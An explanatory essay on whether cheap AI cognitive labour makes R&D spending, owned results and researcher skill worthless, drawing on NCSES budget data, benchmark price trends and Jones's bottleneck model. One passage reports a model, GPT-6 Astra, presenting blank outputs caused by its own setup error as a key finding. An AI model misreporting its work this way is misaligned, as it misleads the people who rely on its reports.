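# Whether cheap cognitive labour makes conventional research and development worthless: spending, bottlenecks and the value of human engineers

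## What research spending buys and what is becoming cheap

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding out something new, or of turning existing knowledge into new products and processes. Companies, universities and governments pay for it, and about two thirds of the money goes to people. AI systems now do some of those people's reading, design, calculation, coding, planning and interpretation, at a price that falls steeply from year to year. One argument is that research done and paid for in the old way will therefore lose its value, as will the skill of human researchers and engineers. Whether this is right depends on what research needs besides thinking, and on who gains from the results.

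Organisations in the United States spent $937 billion on R&D in 2023 and about $993 billion in 2024, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the federal National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). US businesses accounted for $765 billion in 2024, according to SSTI's *Useful Stats*. IT-Online's *Digital firms drive surge in business R&D* (2026) reports, using OECD data, that spending by the world's largest corporate investors has since sped up.

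### What counts as research and development

Statistical offices follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which defines R&D as creative and systematic work that adds to knowledge or devises new applications for it. A project must aim at new findings, rest on an original idea, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that others could reproduce or use. A special programme of blood tests on patients who take a new drug meets these criteria, but routine blood tests don't.

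The OECD divides R&D into basic research, which seeks knowledge with no particular use in view; applied research, which seeks knowledge for a practical aim; and experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make or improve products and processes. For a battery, basic research might study how lithium moves through a solid, applied research would look for a solid that could work in a car battery, and development would turn that solid into cells a factory can make. Most of the money goes to development. According to NCSES, basic research made up 15% of US R&D in 2023 and applied research 19%, and development makes up 80% of the R&D that companies both fund and carry out.

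Two details of the OECD's definition of R&D matter once machines do research. The definition excludes copying and reverse engineering, because they yield no knowledge that is new to the industry. A firm that used AI to reproduce a rival's result would therefore not be doing R&D, although the work would be useful to the firm. The handbook also treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires every project to have a researcher. Read literally, that rule would exclude a project run wholly by AI from the statistics.

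*Conventional research and development* means, from here on, R&D whose thinking is mainly the work of salaried human researchers and engineers.

### What a research budget pays for

The best breakdown of costs comes from a yearly survey of American companies. The table groups their answers for the $681 billion of US R&D that companies funded themselves in 2023, as published in NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*.

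| What the money bought | $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 338.9 | 50% |
| Pay in company stock | 83.3 | 12% |
| Temporary staff and on-site contractors | 27.9 | 4% |
| Materials and supplies | 36.9 | 5% |
| Equipment and facilities, including rent and depreciation | 46.2 | 7% |
| Research and services from other organisations | 65.7 | 10% |
| Royalties and licences | 4.0 | 1% |
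| All other costs | 77.9 | 11% |

The first three rows add up to 66%. This is the *labour share of research spending*, the fraction of a research budget that goes to people. It drops to half if stock and temporary staff are left out. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, also takes a figure of around two thirds from US and OECD sources. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he adds that much of the remaining third goes on buildings and materials, for which AI is no obvious substitute.

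Buildings and machines look small in the table because companies spread their cost over many years as depreciation. Companies' capital spending for R&D in 2023 was $38 billion, including $23.5 billion for machinery and equipment and $4.9 billion for buildings and land improvement. The table has no separate row for computing. A company's own servers count as equipment, and rented computing is presumably counted under services or other costs. AI developers can spend a great deal on computing. Epoch AI estimates in *Our latest work* that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of that is research.

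The labour share is only a rough guide to how much of research is thinking. It includes pay for other work. NCSES classes about a quarter of companies' 2.1 million R&D employees in the United States in 2023 as technicians and another 9% as support staff, and researchers themselves spend part of their day at the bench. The labour share also misses some thinking, because it excludes payments to outside laboratories, which cover the salaries of researchers there.

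### Thinking and experiments

A more useful distinction here is between cognitive labour and experiments. *Cognitive labour* is research work done by thinking, whether a person or an AI does it. An *experiment* is any step that gets an answer by running something, in a laboratory, factory, clinic or computer, instead of by reasoning.

An engineer who wants a battery cell to last longer starts with cognitive labour. She reads what others have tried, works out which reactions wear down the electrode, and picks an additive for the electrolyte (the liquid between the electrodes) that should slow them. Then she runs an experiment. She has a batch of cells made, and a machine charges and discharges them a thousand times to measure how much capacity they keep. If each cycle takes two hours, the test takes 83 days, however quickly she chose the additive.

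A computer simulation of the electrolyte also counts as an experiment, because someone has to run it, pay for the machine time and wait. Good enough theory may let the engineer skip a test, or predict the last nine hundred cycles from the first hundred. How often thinking can replace experiments varies a great deal between fields.

The engineer and her technicians know things they have not written down. A technician may be able to tell from the look of a coating that the cell will fail, without being able to state the rule. Such know-how, held through practice, is *tacit knowledge*. The OECD requires R&D results to be recorded, but the skill of producing them often remains tacit. *Expertise*, in the economic sense, is skill that a task requires and that only some workers have. A skill stops being expertise in this sense when everyone has it or a machine supplies it for pennies, though it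 may be just as useful as before.

### How fast machine thinking has become cheaper

Nobody publishes a price for an hour of machine thinking, so researchers track the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems. The broadest recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill and calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score at different dates over three years. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. By their comparison, it fell six times as fast as the price of computing power and four times as fast as the price of DNA sequencing.

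Their main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

That is much steeper than 13-fold a year, but it fits the wider data, in which the price of a given level of performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. The price falls about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Last year's ability therefore gets cheap very quickly, but a research manager who needs the best model available still pays the early price. The rate also varies by task, from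 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles to 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and earlier work that it reviews found rates of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and nearly 25-fold on another. Nils H. Lehr, commenting under the article by Roodman and Bye, objected that AI companies run at a loss on investors' money, so part of the fall may be subsidy. That could well distort the level of prices, but it can hardly explain the trend, because a subsidy that covered the same fraction of the cost every year would not change the rate of decline. Even at 5-fold a year, a task that cost $100 costs $4 two years later, and at 13-fold it costs about 60 cents.

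### Why a cheap answer is not a cheap piece of research

A benchmark gives the model a complete question whose answer is already known, while research requires deciding which question is worth asking, finding the relevant data and noticing when a result is wrong without an answer key. Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the output by the standard Epoch applies to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of their work if a person had submitted it.

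An error of this kind can become expensive if nobody notices it. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs could return no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have had trouble seeing the mistake.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up in November, tested six models, including the two newest, named in its title. None met the employee standard. The tasks come from one small office, and the pass mark is strict, as a draft that meets two thirds of the requirements can still save its reader hours. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that call for judgement. Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart at the first try most of the time, so Hong and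 colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

As long as a person has to check the output, most of the cost is that person's time. NCSES's figures imply that an R&D employee in an American company costs about $240,000 a year in pay, benefits and stock, or roughly $2 per working minute. One minute of checking costs about 5,000 times as much as a GPQA answer at $0.0004. If the price of the answer fell another 13-fold, the combined cost would fall by less than a tenth of a cent.

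Research also has costs that involve no thinking. Suppose a project costs $100, all its labour is cognitive, and AI does that labour for free and without error. The project still costs $34, a threefold saving that is large by any ordinary standard but nowhere near 725-fold.

### From inputs to progress, and from progress to value

The $34 figure depends on the laboratory running as many experiments for each result as before, which it probably would not. With thinking so cheap, the battery engineer could have an AI examine ten thousand additives on paper and test only the best three. How much this helps depends on the *research production function*, a formula for how much progress a given mix of research inputs yields. Progress can be any measurable outcome, such as the life of a battery cell or the survival of heart patients.

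In Jones's version, research consists of tasks, each performed by a person or a machine. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The effect of AI depends on the *automation share* (the fraction of research tasks that machines perform), how good the machines are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A *bottleneck* is an input or task that limits total progress however plentiful the others become. If the battery laboratory can test only 50 cells at a time, having 10,000 ideas for additives instead of 51 won't make it test them any faster. Economists express the strength of bottlenecks with the *elasticity of substitution*, a number for how easily one input replaces another. A scarce input limits total progress if the elasticity is below 1, but a plentiful input can take its place if the elasticity is above 1.

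The value of a research result can differ from what it cost to produce. National accounts record R&D spending as investment in a stock of knowledge, much as they record spending on factories, and that stock can lose value over time. One measure of its current value is *replacement cost*, which is what it would cost to produce the same result today. Say a company spent $10 million on finding its additive, $7 million of it on thinking and $3 million on testing cells. If AI can now do the thinking for almost nothing, the replacement cost is about $3 million. A competitor who can wait for the tests has little reason to pay more than that for the result, regardless of its value on the company's books.

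Economists distinguish the *private return* on research, which is the gain to whoever paid for it, from the *social return*, which is the gain to everyone. The company's private return is the extra profit on its longer-lasting batteries. The social return also includes what drivers save on replacements and what other firms learn from the discovery. If a competitor reproduces the additive cheaply and prices fall, the additive still works as well as before, but the company loses profit while its customers gain. Basic research has always been an extreme case because the people who do it generally publish their results instead of selling them, so whoever pays may earn next to nothing from work that others use for decades.

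## The argument that conventional research becomes worthless

If anyone could cheaply reproduce any research result, every owner of research would be in the battery company's position. Some writers expect roughly that. Others conclude that money spent on human researchers today is already wasted, or that employers will soon stop paying much for research skill. These writers rarely spell out everything they assume. In full, the argument has five premises:

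1. AI makes research thinking of human quality very cheap.
2. Thinking is most of what research budgets pay for.
3. No other input holds results back.
4. Having a result now is worth little more than having it later.
5. The owner of a result cannot stop others from reproducing it.

If all five are true, a funder who waits gets the same result for almost nothing. A funder who pays for the research now can't recover the cost, because others will soon offer the same thing for less.

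### What the premises assume

"Very cheap" cognitive labour covers a wide range of scenarios. In *Automating AI Research*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) concludes from published papers and products that "all the pieces are in place" to automate the engineering side of building AI systems. Clark adds that, if current trends continue, models may also become creative enough to replace human researchers as a source of new ideas. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours interview with a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, describes a more extreme scenario. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. If AI could do the work of top professionals on the same power, one cent of electricity would buy research that now costs hundreds of dollars. That would be at least a 10,000-fold fall in cost, excluding the chips.

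The words "of human quality" matter as much as the price, because if a person still has to check the thinking, the buyer must also pay for that person's time.

The premise about other inputs is separate from the premise about budgets, because something research physically requires can be a bottleneck even if it takes up only a tiny part of the budget. Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?* compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, and gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold. The argument works only if research has no weak link outside thinking. For example, once an AI has designed a drug, trials, factories and permits must not hold it up for long.

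The value of having a result early depends on its use. A city that expects floods next spring needs better pumps now, while a company planning a reactor for 2045 can wait for the right alloy. An owner may be able to prevent others from reproducing a result by keeping the method secret or patenting it. A patent can keep a rival off the market even if the rival found the same thing independently.

### Three meanings of "worthless"

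People who call research worthless may mean spending on research, results that someone already owns, or the skill of doing research. These claims depend on different premises, and one can be true while the others are false.

The claim about spending is that money paid for human research now is wasted. In the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025), a researcher at Anthropic, warned scientists that they might work extremely hard for two years on a project they could have done "in three days if you just waited two years". Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, similarly said in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024) that many current projects "have basically no lasting value" because they yield at best two or three years of use before an AI could have done them. Branwen makes an exception for writing down what an AI could not work out later, such as a person's preferences.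 The exception would presumably also cover measurements of a melting glacier.

Two or three years of use can be enough to justify a project's cost. A $100 million project that saves a company $50 million a year has paid for itself after two years, even if an AI could then repeat it for nothing. So the money is wasted only if having the result early is worth little. The argument also requires thinking to be cheap, to take up most of the budget and to be the only thing holding results back, since otherwise waiting would save little. A company has to consider whether others can reproduce its result, though it might earn enough from a patent to justify going first. Reproduction doesn't matter to a government that gives its results away.

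One part of the argument is that existing results lose their market value. In *What will AI do to (p)research?*, the economist Joshua Gans writes, "Research could be cheaper than search." An AI might work out an answer again with less effort than it takes to find the existing one in a library, although Gans limits this to questions where doing so is physically possible.

One version of the argument concerns commercial software. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), presented as "a scenario, not a prediction", imagines a developer using AI coding tools to copy the core of a business software product in weeks. A large customer threatens to replace its supplier this way and gets a 30% discount. Sellers of simpler tools do much worse. Even in this scenario, the supplier keeps 70% of its price, partly because a customer that builds its own software also has to run and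 support it.

Results lose their value in this way only if they are cheap to reproduce and their owner cannot stop others from reproducing them. Cheap reproduction again requires that thinking is cheap, that it makes up a large share of the budget, and that no other input holds up the work. Having a result early is valuable only until a rival finishes reproducing it.

Results can also lose their value without anyone reproducing them. Sohl-Dickstein points out that people once spent whole careers hand-designing the features that programs should look for in images. Larger models trained on more data then made those features unnecessary, and now "none of their work is relevant at all for the present". This ordinary obsolescence has little to do with how much the old results would cost to reproduce, though AI may well speed it up.

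The claim about skill is that human researchers can no longer charge much for what they know how to do. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives this a formal basis. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount *X* of any kind of work is then

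*X* = *L* + *Q*/*α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing power used for that work, and *α* is the computing power it takes to replace one unit of labour. Because the two sources simply add up, an employer won't pay a person more than the computing would cost. If an AI needs $4 of computing to do an hour of an engineer's analysis, the engineer can't charge more than $4 for that hour.

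The engineer could switch to other work, so the ceiling on her wage depends on whichever task she can do that takes the most computing to replace. That ceiling is above zero and needn't be low. Restrepo concludes that AI makes labour "replicable through costly computation" rather than redundant. In the model, average wages end up higher than before such AI, while labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

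This ceiling applies whether thinking makes up 5% or 95% of a project's cost, and it doesn't depend on patents or the value of getting results early. The claim about skill therefore depends almost entirely on thinking being so cheap that AI can replace the researcher cheaply in every well-paid task she could switch to. A shortage of test equipment would not protect her wage, but a shortage of labour that only people can provide might raise it, if she can provide it.

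Others are less optimistic about wages than Restrepo. Sohl-Dickstein expects a period in which the best people are "extremely in demand before demand drops to almost nothing". In CitriniResearch's scenario, professional pay falls, which Fortune (2026) describes as an unwinding of the "intelligence premium", roughly the extra pay people earn because intelligence is scarce. Western University's *Research and the commodification of intelligence* presents a model in which the amount of human research labour halves every 16/(*σ* − 1) months, where *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between people and AI. It halves every 16 months at an elasticity of 2 and every 32 months at 1.5, and the decline slows to nothing as the elasticity approaches 1. Even when AI can easily replace people, some human labour remains in the model for oversight, hands-on tasks and regulation.

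The table shows which premises each claim depends on.

| Premise | Money spent now is wasted | Existing results lose their market value | Research skill loses its price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research thinking becomes very cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes, for every well-paid task the researcher could do |
| Thinking is most of the budget | Yes | Yes | No |
| No other input holds results back | Yes | Yes | Only if that input is a skill she has |
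| A result now is worth little more than later | Yes | Only if copying takes long | No |
| The owner cannot stop reproduction | For companies | Yes | No |

A vaccine developed during an epidemic could justify its full cost even if anyone could reproduce the research for very little money three years later. A drug company's patents could keep their value even if pay fell sharply for the chemists whose work earned them.

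### What it would cost to repeat a $100 million project

If a project costs $100 million and labour accounts for two thirds of that, labour costs $66.7 million and everything else costs $33.3 million. If AI made all the labour 100 times cheaper, the labour would cost $0.7 million and the replacement cost of the project would be about $34 million. The 10,000-fold fall in Shulman's scenario would only lower the replacement cost to $33.3 million.

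If labour becomes *k* times cheaper and everything else becomes *m* times cheaper, the replacement cost in millions of dollars is

66.7/*k* + 33.3/*m*.

If labour becomes 100 times cheaper and everything else halves in price, the total falls to about $17 million. If everything else becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls to $4 million. It reaches $1 million only if everything else also becomes 100 times cheaper.

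If the rest of the budget is divided as in NCSES's survey of American companies, $9.5 million goes to other organisations for research and services, $6.7 million to equipment and facilities, $5.3 million to materials and supplies, and nearly $12 million to royalties and other costs. If two thirds of the money paid to other organisations is for labour, and that labour also becomes 100 times cheaper, the replacement cost drops to just under $28 million.

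For the cost to fall much further, instruments, buildings, materials and energy would have to become cheaper. Robots that could build and run laboratories would help, and Shulman's scenario includes robots that do any physical work the economy requires. Researchers could also use fewer of these resources if theory replaced most of their experiments. Repeating the work would also have to be quick, because a buyer who needs three years to repeat a set of tests might pay far more than the replacement cost for a finished result.

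The example treats all labour as thinking, which makes the replacement cost too low. In *Science*, a report to the US president, Kratsios (2026), the director of the White House science office, expects AI to shorten the time from question to answer but adds that "we will still need human hands to build the instrument or prototype". If a quarter of the labour bill goes to such work at today's wages, the replacement cost is about $50 million.

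A research result becomes worthless in the market only if rivals can reproduce it cheaply and are allowed to. If a result will earn $300 million and a patent keeps everyone else out, it is still worth about $300 million to the patent holder, even if a rival could repeat the research for $34 million.

### Why a low price does not mean that research is useless

All three claims are about money: what a funder could have saved, what a buyer would pay for a result, and what an employer would pay for a skill. None implies that knowledge is useless. "Computer" was once the job of doing calculations by hand. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the work of millions of these people now costs almost nothing, and that the world uses billions of times as much of that kind of calculation. People stopped buying printed logarithm tables and employers stopped paying for quick arithmetic, but engineers still need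 the answers as much as ever.

The claims also don't imply that research should stop. Even if paying people to do a project now is a waste, the project may be worth doing later or by machine. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) explains that, under standard price theory, people use more of an input when it gets cheaper and find new uses for it. Its substitutes may lose value, while its complements, the things people use along with it, may gain value. Human thinking is a substitute for machine thinking where both can do the same job, but a laboratory that can test the machine's ideas is a complement. Cheaper machine thinking could therefore lead to more research and raise the price of laboratory time.

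Callaghan (2025), in *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery*, reaches a similar conclusion from a premise close to the argument's: "The marginal cost of ideation is in collapse." Callaghan sets the cost of a new idea at *C*₀/(1 + *αA*), where *C*₀ is its cost without AI, *A* is the capability of AI, and *α* here is how strongly that capability lowers the cost. Once *αA* reaches 99, an idea costs a hundredth of what it did. The formula is an assumption, with no data behind it. As ideas get cheaper in this model, the best use of money shifts from producing them to checking and applying them, and Callaghan expects human work in guiding research to become "more vital, not less".

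People may also go on doing research for its own sake. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* objects that those who expect AI to make scientists unnecessary look only at science's useful output. It compares science with chess, which more people play now than ever before, even though a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess.com has more than 150 million members. But most of them play for pleasure and nobody pays them to play, so while the comparison is a good reason to think that people will still want to do science, it gives little reason to think that anyone will pay them a salary for it.

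## How thinking and other inputs combine in research

With labour 100 times cheaper, repeating a $100 million project would cost about $34 million if the laboratory ran as many experiments as before, and less if it ran fewer. The saving depends on how well extra thinking makes up for fewer experiments. Jones's model of research can be used to calculate this saving and how much faster research goes as machines improve.

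### Tasks, people and machines

The model starts with an outcome to improve, *Z*, which can be as narrow as the life of a battery cell or as broad as human longevity. Improving it requires many tasks. For a cancer drug, they include finding the mutation behind the tumour, working out the structure of the protein involved, finding a compound that disrupts it, and testing that compound in cells, animals and people. Jones places the tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, with half of them between 0 and 0.5.

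In the model, people can do every task and machines can do a fraction *γ* of them, called the automation share. The output of a task is the number of people or machines working on it multiplied by their productivity. For simplicity, people have the same productivity, *H*, at every task. Machine productivity, *m*, varies by task. For example, a microscope outperforms the eye by far more than a word processor outperforms a pen.

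A laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine produces at least as much per dollar as a researcher. If a researcher costs *w* an hour and produces *H*, and a machine costs *µ* an hour and produces *m*, the machine's cost advantage is *mw*/*Hµ*, which must be at least 1. Suppose a researcher costs $120 an hour and analyses two samples an hour, while a machine costs $30 an hour and analyses five. Each sample costs $60 with the researcher and $6 with the machine, so the machine's cost advantage is 10. An AI that is slower than the researcher can still be given the task if it is cheap enough.

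To get from tasks to progress, Jones uses the formula

d*Z*/d*t* = *ζZ*^*φ* × [∫ *r*(*j*)^*θ* d*j*]^(1/*θ*),

where *r*(*j*) is the output of task *j* and the integral runs over all tasks from 0 to 1. The bracket is an average of these outputs, and *θ* determines what kind. At *θ* = 1 it is the ordinary average, in which doing well at one task makes up for doing badly at another. At 0 it is the geometric mean and at −1 the harmonic mean, which give low outputs more weight. At minus infinity it equals the lowest output, so the worst task alone sets the pace. The factor in front combines a constant, *ζ*, with a term for whether progress gets easier or harder as *Z* rises.

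Jones assumes that *θ* is below 0. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) made the same assumption about the output of a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Benjamin Jones is a co-author). They call this a "weak link" production function.

### The elasticity of substitution

The parameter *θ* is another way of writing the elasticity of substitution, *σ*:

*σ* = 1/(1 − *θ*).

The harmonic mean, with *θ* at −1, has an elasticity of 0.5. This means that if the price of thinking falls by 1% relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about 0.5% more thinking per experiment. The table shows what happens if thinking becomes 100 times cheaper and the price of experiments stays the same.

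| Elasticity | Thinking per experiment | Spending on thinking per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Falls to a hundredth |
| 0.5 | 10 times as much | Falls to a tenth |
| 1 | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| 2 | 10,000 times as much | Rises 100-fold |

When thinking gets cheaper, a laboratory spends more on it if the elasticity of substitution between thinking and other research inputs is above 1, because the laboratory uses so much more of it. If the elasticity is below 1, use grows too slowly to offset the lower price, and spending on thinking falls.

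### When one input becomes infinitely good

Take a cancer project with two equally important halves, design and testing, each with an output of 1. The average is 1, whichever kind of average one takes. If AI then does the design perfectly, instantly and for free, the ordinary average becomes infinite, and so does the geometric mean. But the harmonic mean is

2/(1/1 + 1/∞) = 2.

Progress only doubles, because testing goes no faster than before. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Jones (2026) used a similar example to explain why, because of bottlenecks, even a superintelligent AI might speed up research only modestly.

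Progress doubles if the laboratory does as much testing as before. But once design is free, the laboratory can also spend its old design budget on testing. If design took half the total budget, the laboratory can now afford twice as much testing, and progress becomes four times as fast.

Jones's main results include this shift of money. Suppose that the elasticity is 0.5, that machines account for a fraction *s* of research spending, and that they become *λ* times as productive at the tasks they already do. Progress then speeds up by a factor of

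1/(*s*/√*λ* + 1 − *s*)².

Jones sets *s* at one third, the share of research spending that doesn't go to people. With infinitely productive machines, *s*/√*λ* falls to zero and progress becomes 1/(2/3)² = 2.25 times as fast. Machines 10 times as productive as today's would achieve more than half of that gain, making progress 1.7 times as fast. Machines 100 times as productive would make it 2.04 times as fast.

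Even the figure of 2.25 overstates the effect of AI alone, because it assumes that every telescope, centrifuge and particle accelerator becomes infinitely productive too. If AI does half of the machine tasks and the other equipment stays as it is, only a sixth of the budget goes on tasks that improve. Infinitely good AI would then make progress 1/(5/6)² = 1.44 times as fast.

### When AI takes over human tasks

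Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over tasks that people do now, because researchers can then concentrate on the rest. These tasks may include choosing what to investigate. Jones says in his talk that AI's advantage here is breadth. Researchers tend to do worse the further they move from their own field, and this penalty has grown since the 1970s, whereas a language model is trained on text from every field. Google DeepMind's GNoME, a more specialised system, has predicted about ten times as many stable materials as scientists knew before, but somebody still has to make those materials and find out what they are good for.

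Jones assumes that machines currently do half of all research tasks. Since they take up only a third of the budget, they must already be four times as cost-effective as people at those tasks. If people keep a fraction *ρ* of their present tasks, and the number of machine tasks grows by a factor *a*, progress speeds up by a factor of

1/(*as*/√*λ* + *ρ*(1 − *s*))².

If infinitely good machines take over 25% of human tasks, *ρ* is 0.75 and progress becomes 1/(0.75 × 2/3)² = 4 times as fast. If they take over 90%, progress becomes 225 times as fast. The table shows the formula's results for these cases and for less extreme ones.

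| Machine productivity | AI takes over no human tasks | 25% | 50% | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 10 times | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 14 | 22.5 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 59 | 225 |
| Infinite | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 225 | No limit |

Automating more tasks and improving the machines each do little alone. Progress would be 2.25 times as fast if machines no better than today's did every task. The speedup would be the same if machines became perfect at the tasks they already do but took on no new ones.

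The highest figures again depend on laboratory instruments improving as much as AI. If instruments do half of the present machine tasks and don't improve, the limit for taking over 90% of human tasks falls from 225 to 18. Equipment, rather than people, is then most of what still holds research back.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Jones asks what it would take for such systems to make progress ten times as fast, an acceleration comparable to that of economic growth in the industrial revolution. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to take over about half of human research tasks, however capable it was. The machines would need to become about 100 times as productive if they took over 60% of human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if they took over 80%.

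All these figures are for the immediate jump in speed. Jones expects part of the boost to fade in economic growth and computer chips, because each further percentage gain in these areas has tended to take more research than the last. The gains should also be larger in software and pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, than in particle physics.

### Cheaper progress and cheaper copies

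Progress in the model is proportional to the research budget, so a laboratory that works 2.25 times as fast on the same budget makes 2.25 times as much progress per dollar. Better machines never reduce progress per dollar, because the laboratory uses them only where they save money.

This counts against the claim that AI makes money spent on human researchers worthless. In the 2.25 case, people still do every task they do now, and a dollar spent on their work achieves more. Jones estimates that society gets back at least $5 for every dollar of R&D. If a unit of progress stays equally valuable, the same dollar would return more than $11. But a funder who expects machines to keep improving has a reason to wait, because a dollar would then buy more progress next year.

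Results that somebody already owns become cheaper to reproduce. If a dollar buys 2.25 times as much progress, a rival can match a $100 million result for $44 million. The effect is larger if AI does all the labour at a hundredth of its present cost. With experiments at today's prices and an elasticity of 0.5, the replacement cost in millions of dollars is

100 × (0.67/√100 + 0.33)² = 16.

That is about half the earlier $34 million. If labour were free, the replacement cost would be $11 million. The rival would run a third as many experiments as the original laboratory and put far more thought into each.

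### Why people could get more of the budget

As long as the automation share stays the same, better machines shift spending towards people. In Jones's example, people receive 67% of the budget today. Their share would rise to 86% if machines became 10 times as productive, and to 95% if they became 100 times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.5, when machine work falls to a hundredth of its old price, a laboratory buys only 10 times as much of it relative to human work, so machines take a smaller share of the budget.

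Aghion and colleagues base this on the economist William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farms produce far more than they used to, but people want only so much extra food. Food prices fell faster than sales grew, and a rising share of spending went to services, which are harder to improve. Jones told the San Francisco audience that "bottlenecks save labor" because the money goes to whatever remains difficult.

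By contrast, people's share of the budget falls when AI takes over their tasks. If AI took over 90% of human tasks, leaving people with 5% of all tasks, their share would fall from 67% to about 10% at today's machine productivity. If machines also became 100 times as productive, people would still receive about half of the budget.

The outcome depends on which change happens faster. In one economy-wide simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. People end up doing almost nothing but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they keep are essential and expensive. People could likewise keep a large share of a research budget, but only if AI never takes over every task.

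Spending a larger share of the budget on people doesn't necessarily raise pay for today's researchers. Jones treats wages as fixed because R&D is only about 3% of the economy, so in the model the extra money pays for more people at the same wage. A laboratory may also want different people, with fewer engineers and more technicians, if AI designs the batteries and people still have to build and test them.

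### How strong the bottlenecks are

Nearly all of these results assume an elasticity of 0.5. Jones takes that number mainly from *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated the elasticity separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It appeared to be below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5.

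Ahmadpoor and Jones compared different people, not better and worse machines, which weakens this evidence. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same principles apply. But the work of two researchers on a team may combine quite differently from that of an AI and a laboratory. A careless co-author can ruin a brilliant colleague's paper, which would make the estimated elasticity low, but we could infer little from that about whether a week of extra analysis could replace a month of testing.

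Jones also points to Amdahl's law, a rule about computers from 1967. If a program spends two thirds of its time calculating and one third reading data, infinitely fast calculation makes the whole program three times as fast. The overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. The law assumes that the program's work stays the same, but the computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster computers take on bigger problems. If thinking cost nothing, a laboratory would likewise change its plans, so the law fits a laboratory that repeats fixed steps better than one that can redesign them.

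Jones also argues that economists have already had a nearly infinite improvement in one of their main tasks, regression, which measures how one quantity varies with others. A regression on a million observations would take a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in seconds. Yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up by nearly as much since statistical software arrived.

The comparison is suggestive, but it can't give a precise number. Jones admits that progress in economics is hard to measure. Economists without computers also used less data or asked other questions, rather than spending lifetimes on single regressions. And a small acceleration may mean only that calculation was never a large part of the cost. If it took up 5% of the budget, making it free would speed up progress by a factor of 1.1 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.3 at 0.8, and nobody could detect that difference in the history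 of economics.

The consequences of failure also give a clue to the elasticity. Jones reasons that if failure at any one task makes the whole project fail, the elasticity can't be above 1. That seems right for much of engineering, since a rocket with 2% of its parts broken may not fly. This rules out easy substitution, but the elasticity could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the results differ enormously within that range.

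### Evidence from research capital

*R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) finds weaker bottlenecks between researchers and research capital, such as laboratory equipment and computers. Using US data from 1968 to 2019, it estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8 between the two in producing patent applications. The results are broadly similar when research output is measured by breakthrough patents or productivity growth.

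This may be compatible with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. A laboratory that buys more machines can also use them for some tasks that people used to do, so people and machines may replace each other more easily than one task replaces another.

The table shows what different elasticities would imply, using the same formulas and with everything except labour still taking one-third of spending. The speed-ups are for infinitely good machines that take over no new tasks. The costs assume that AI does all the labour.

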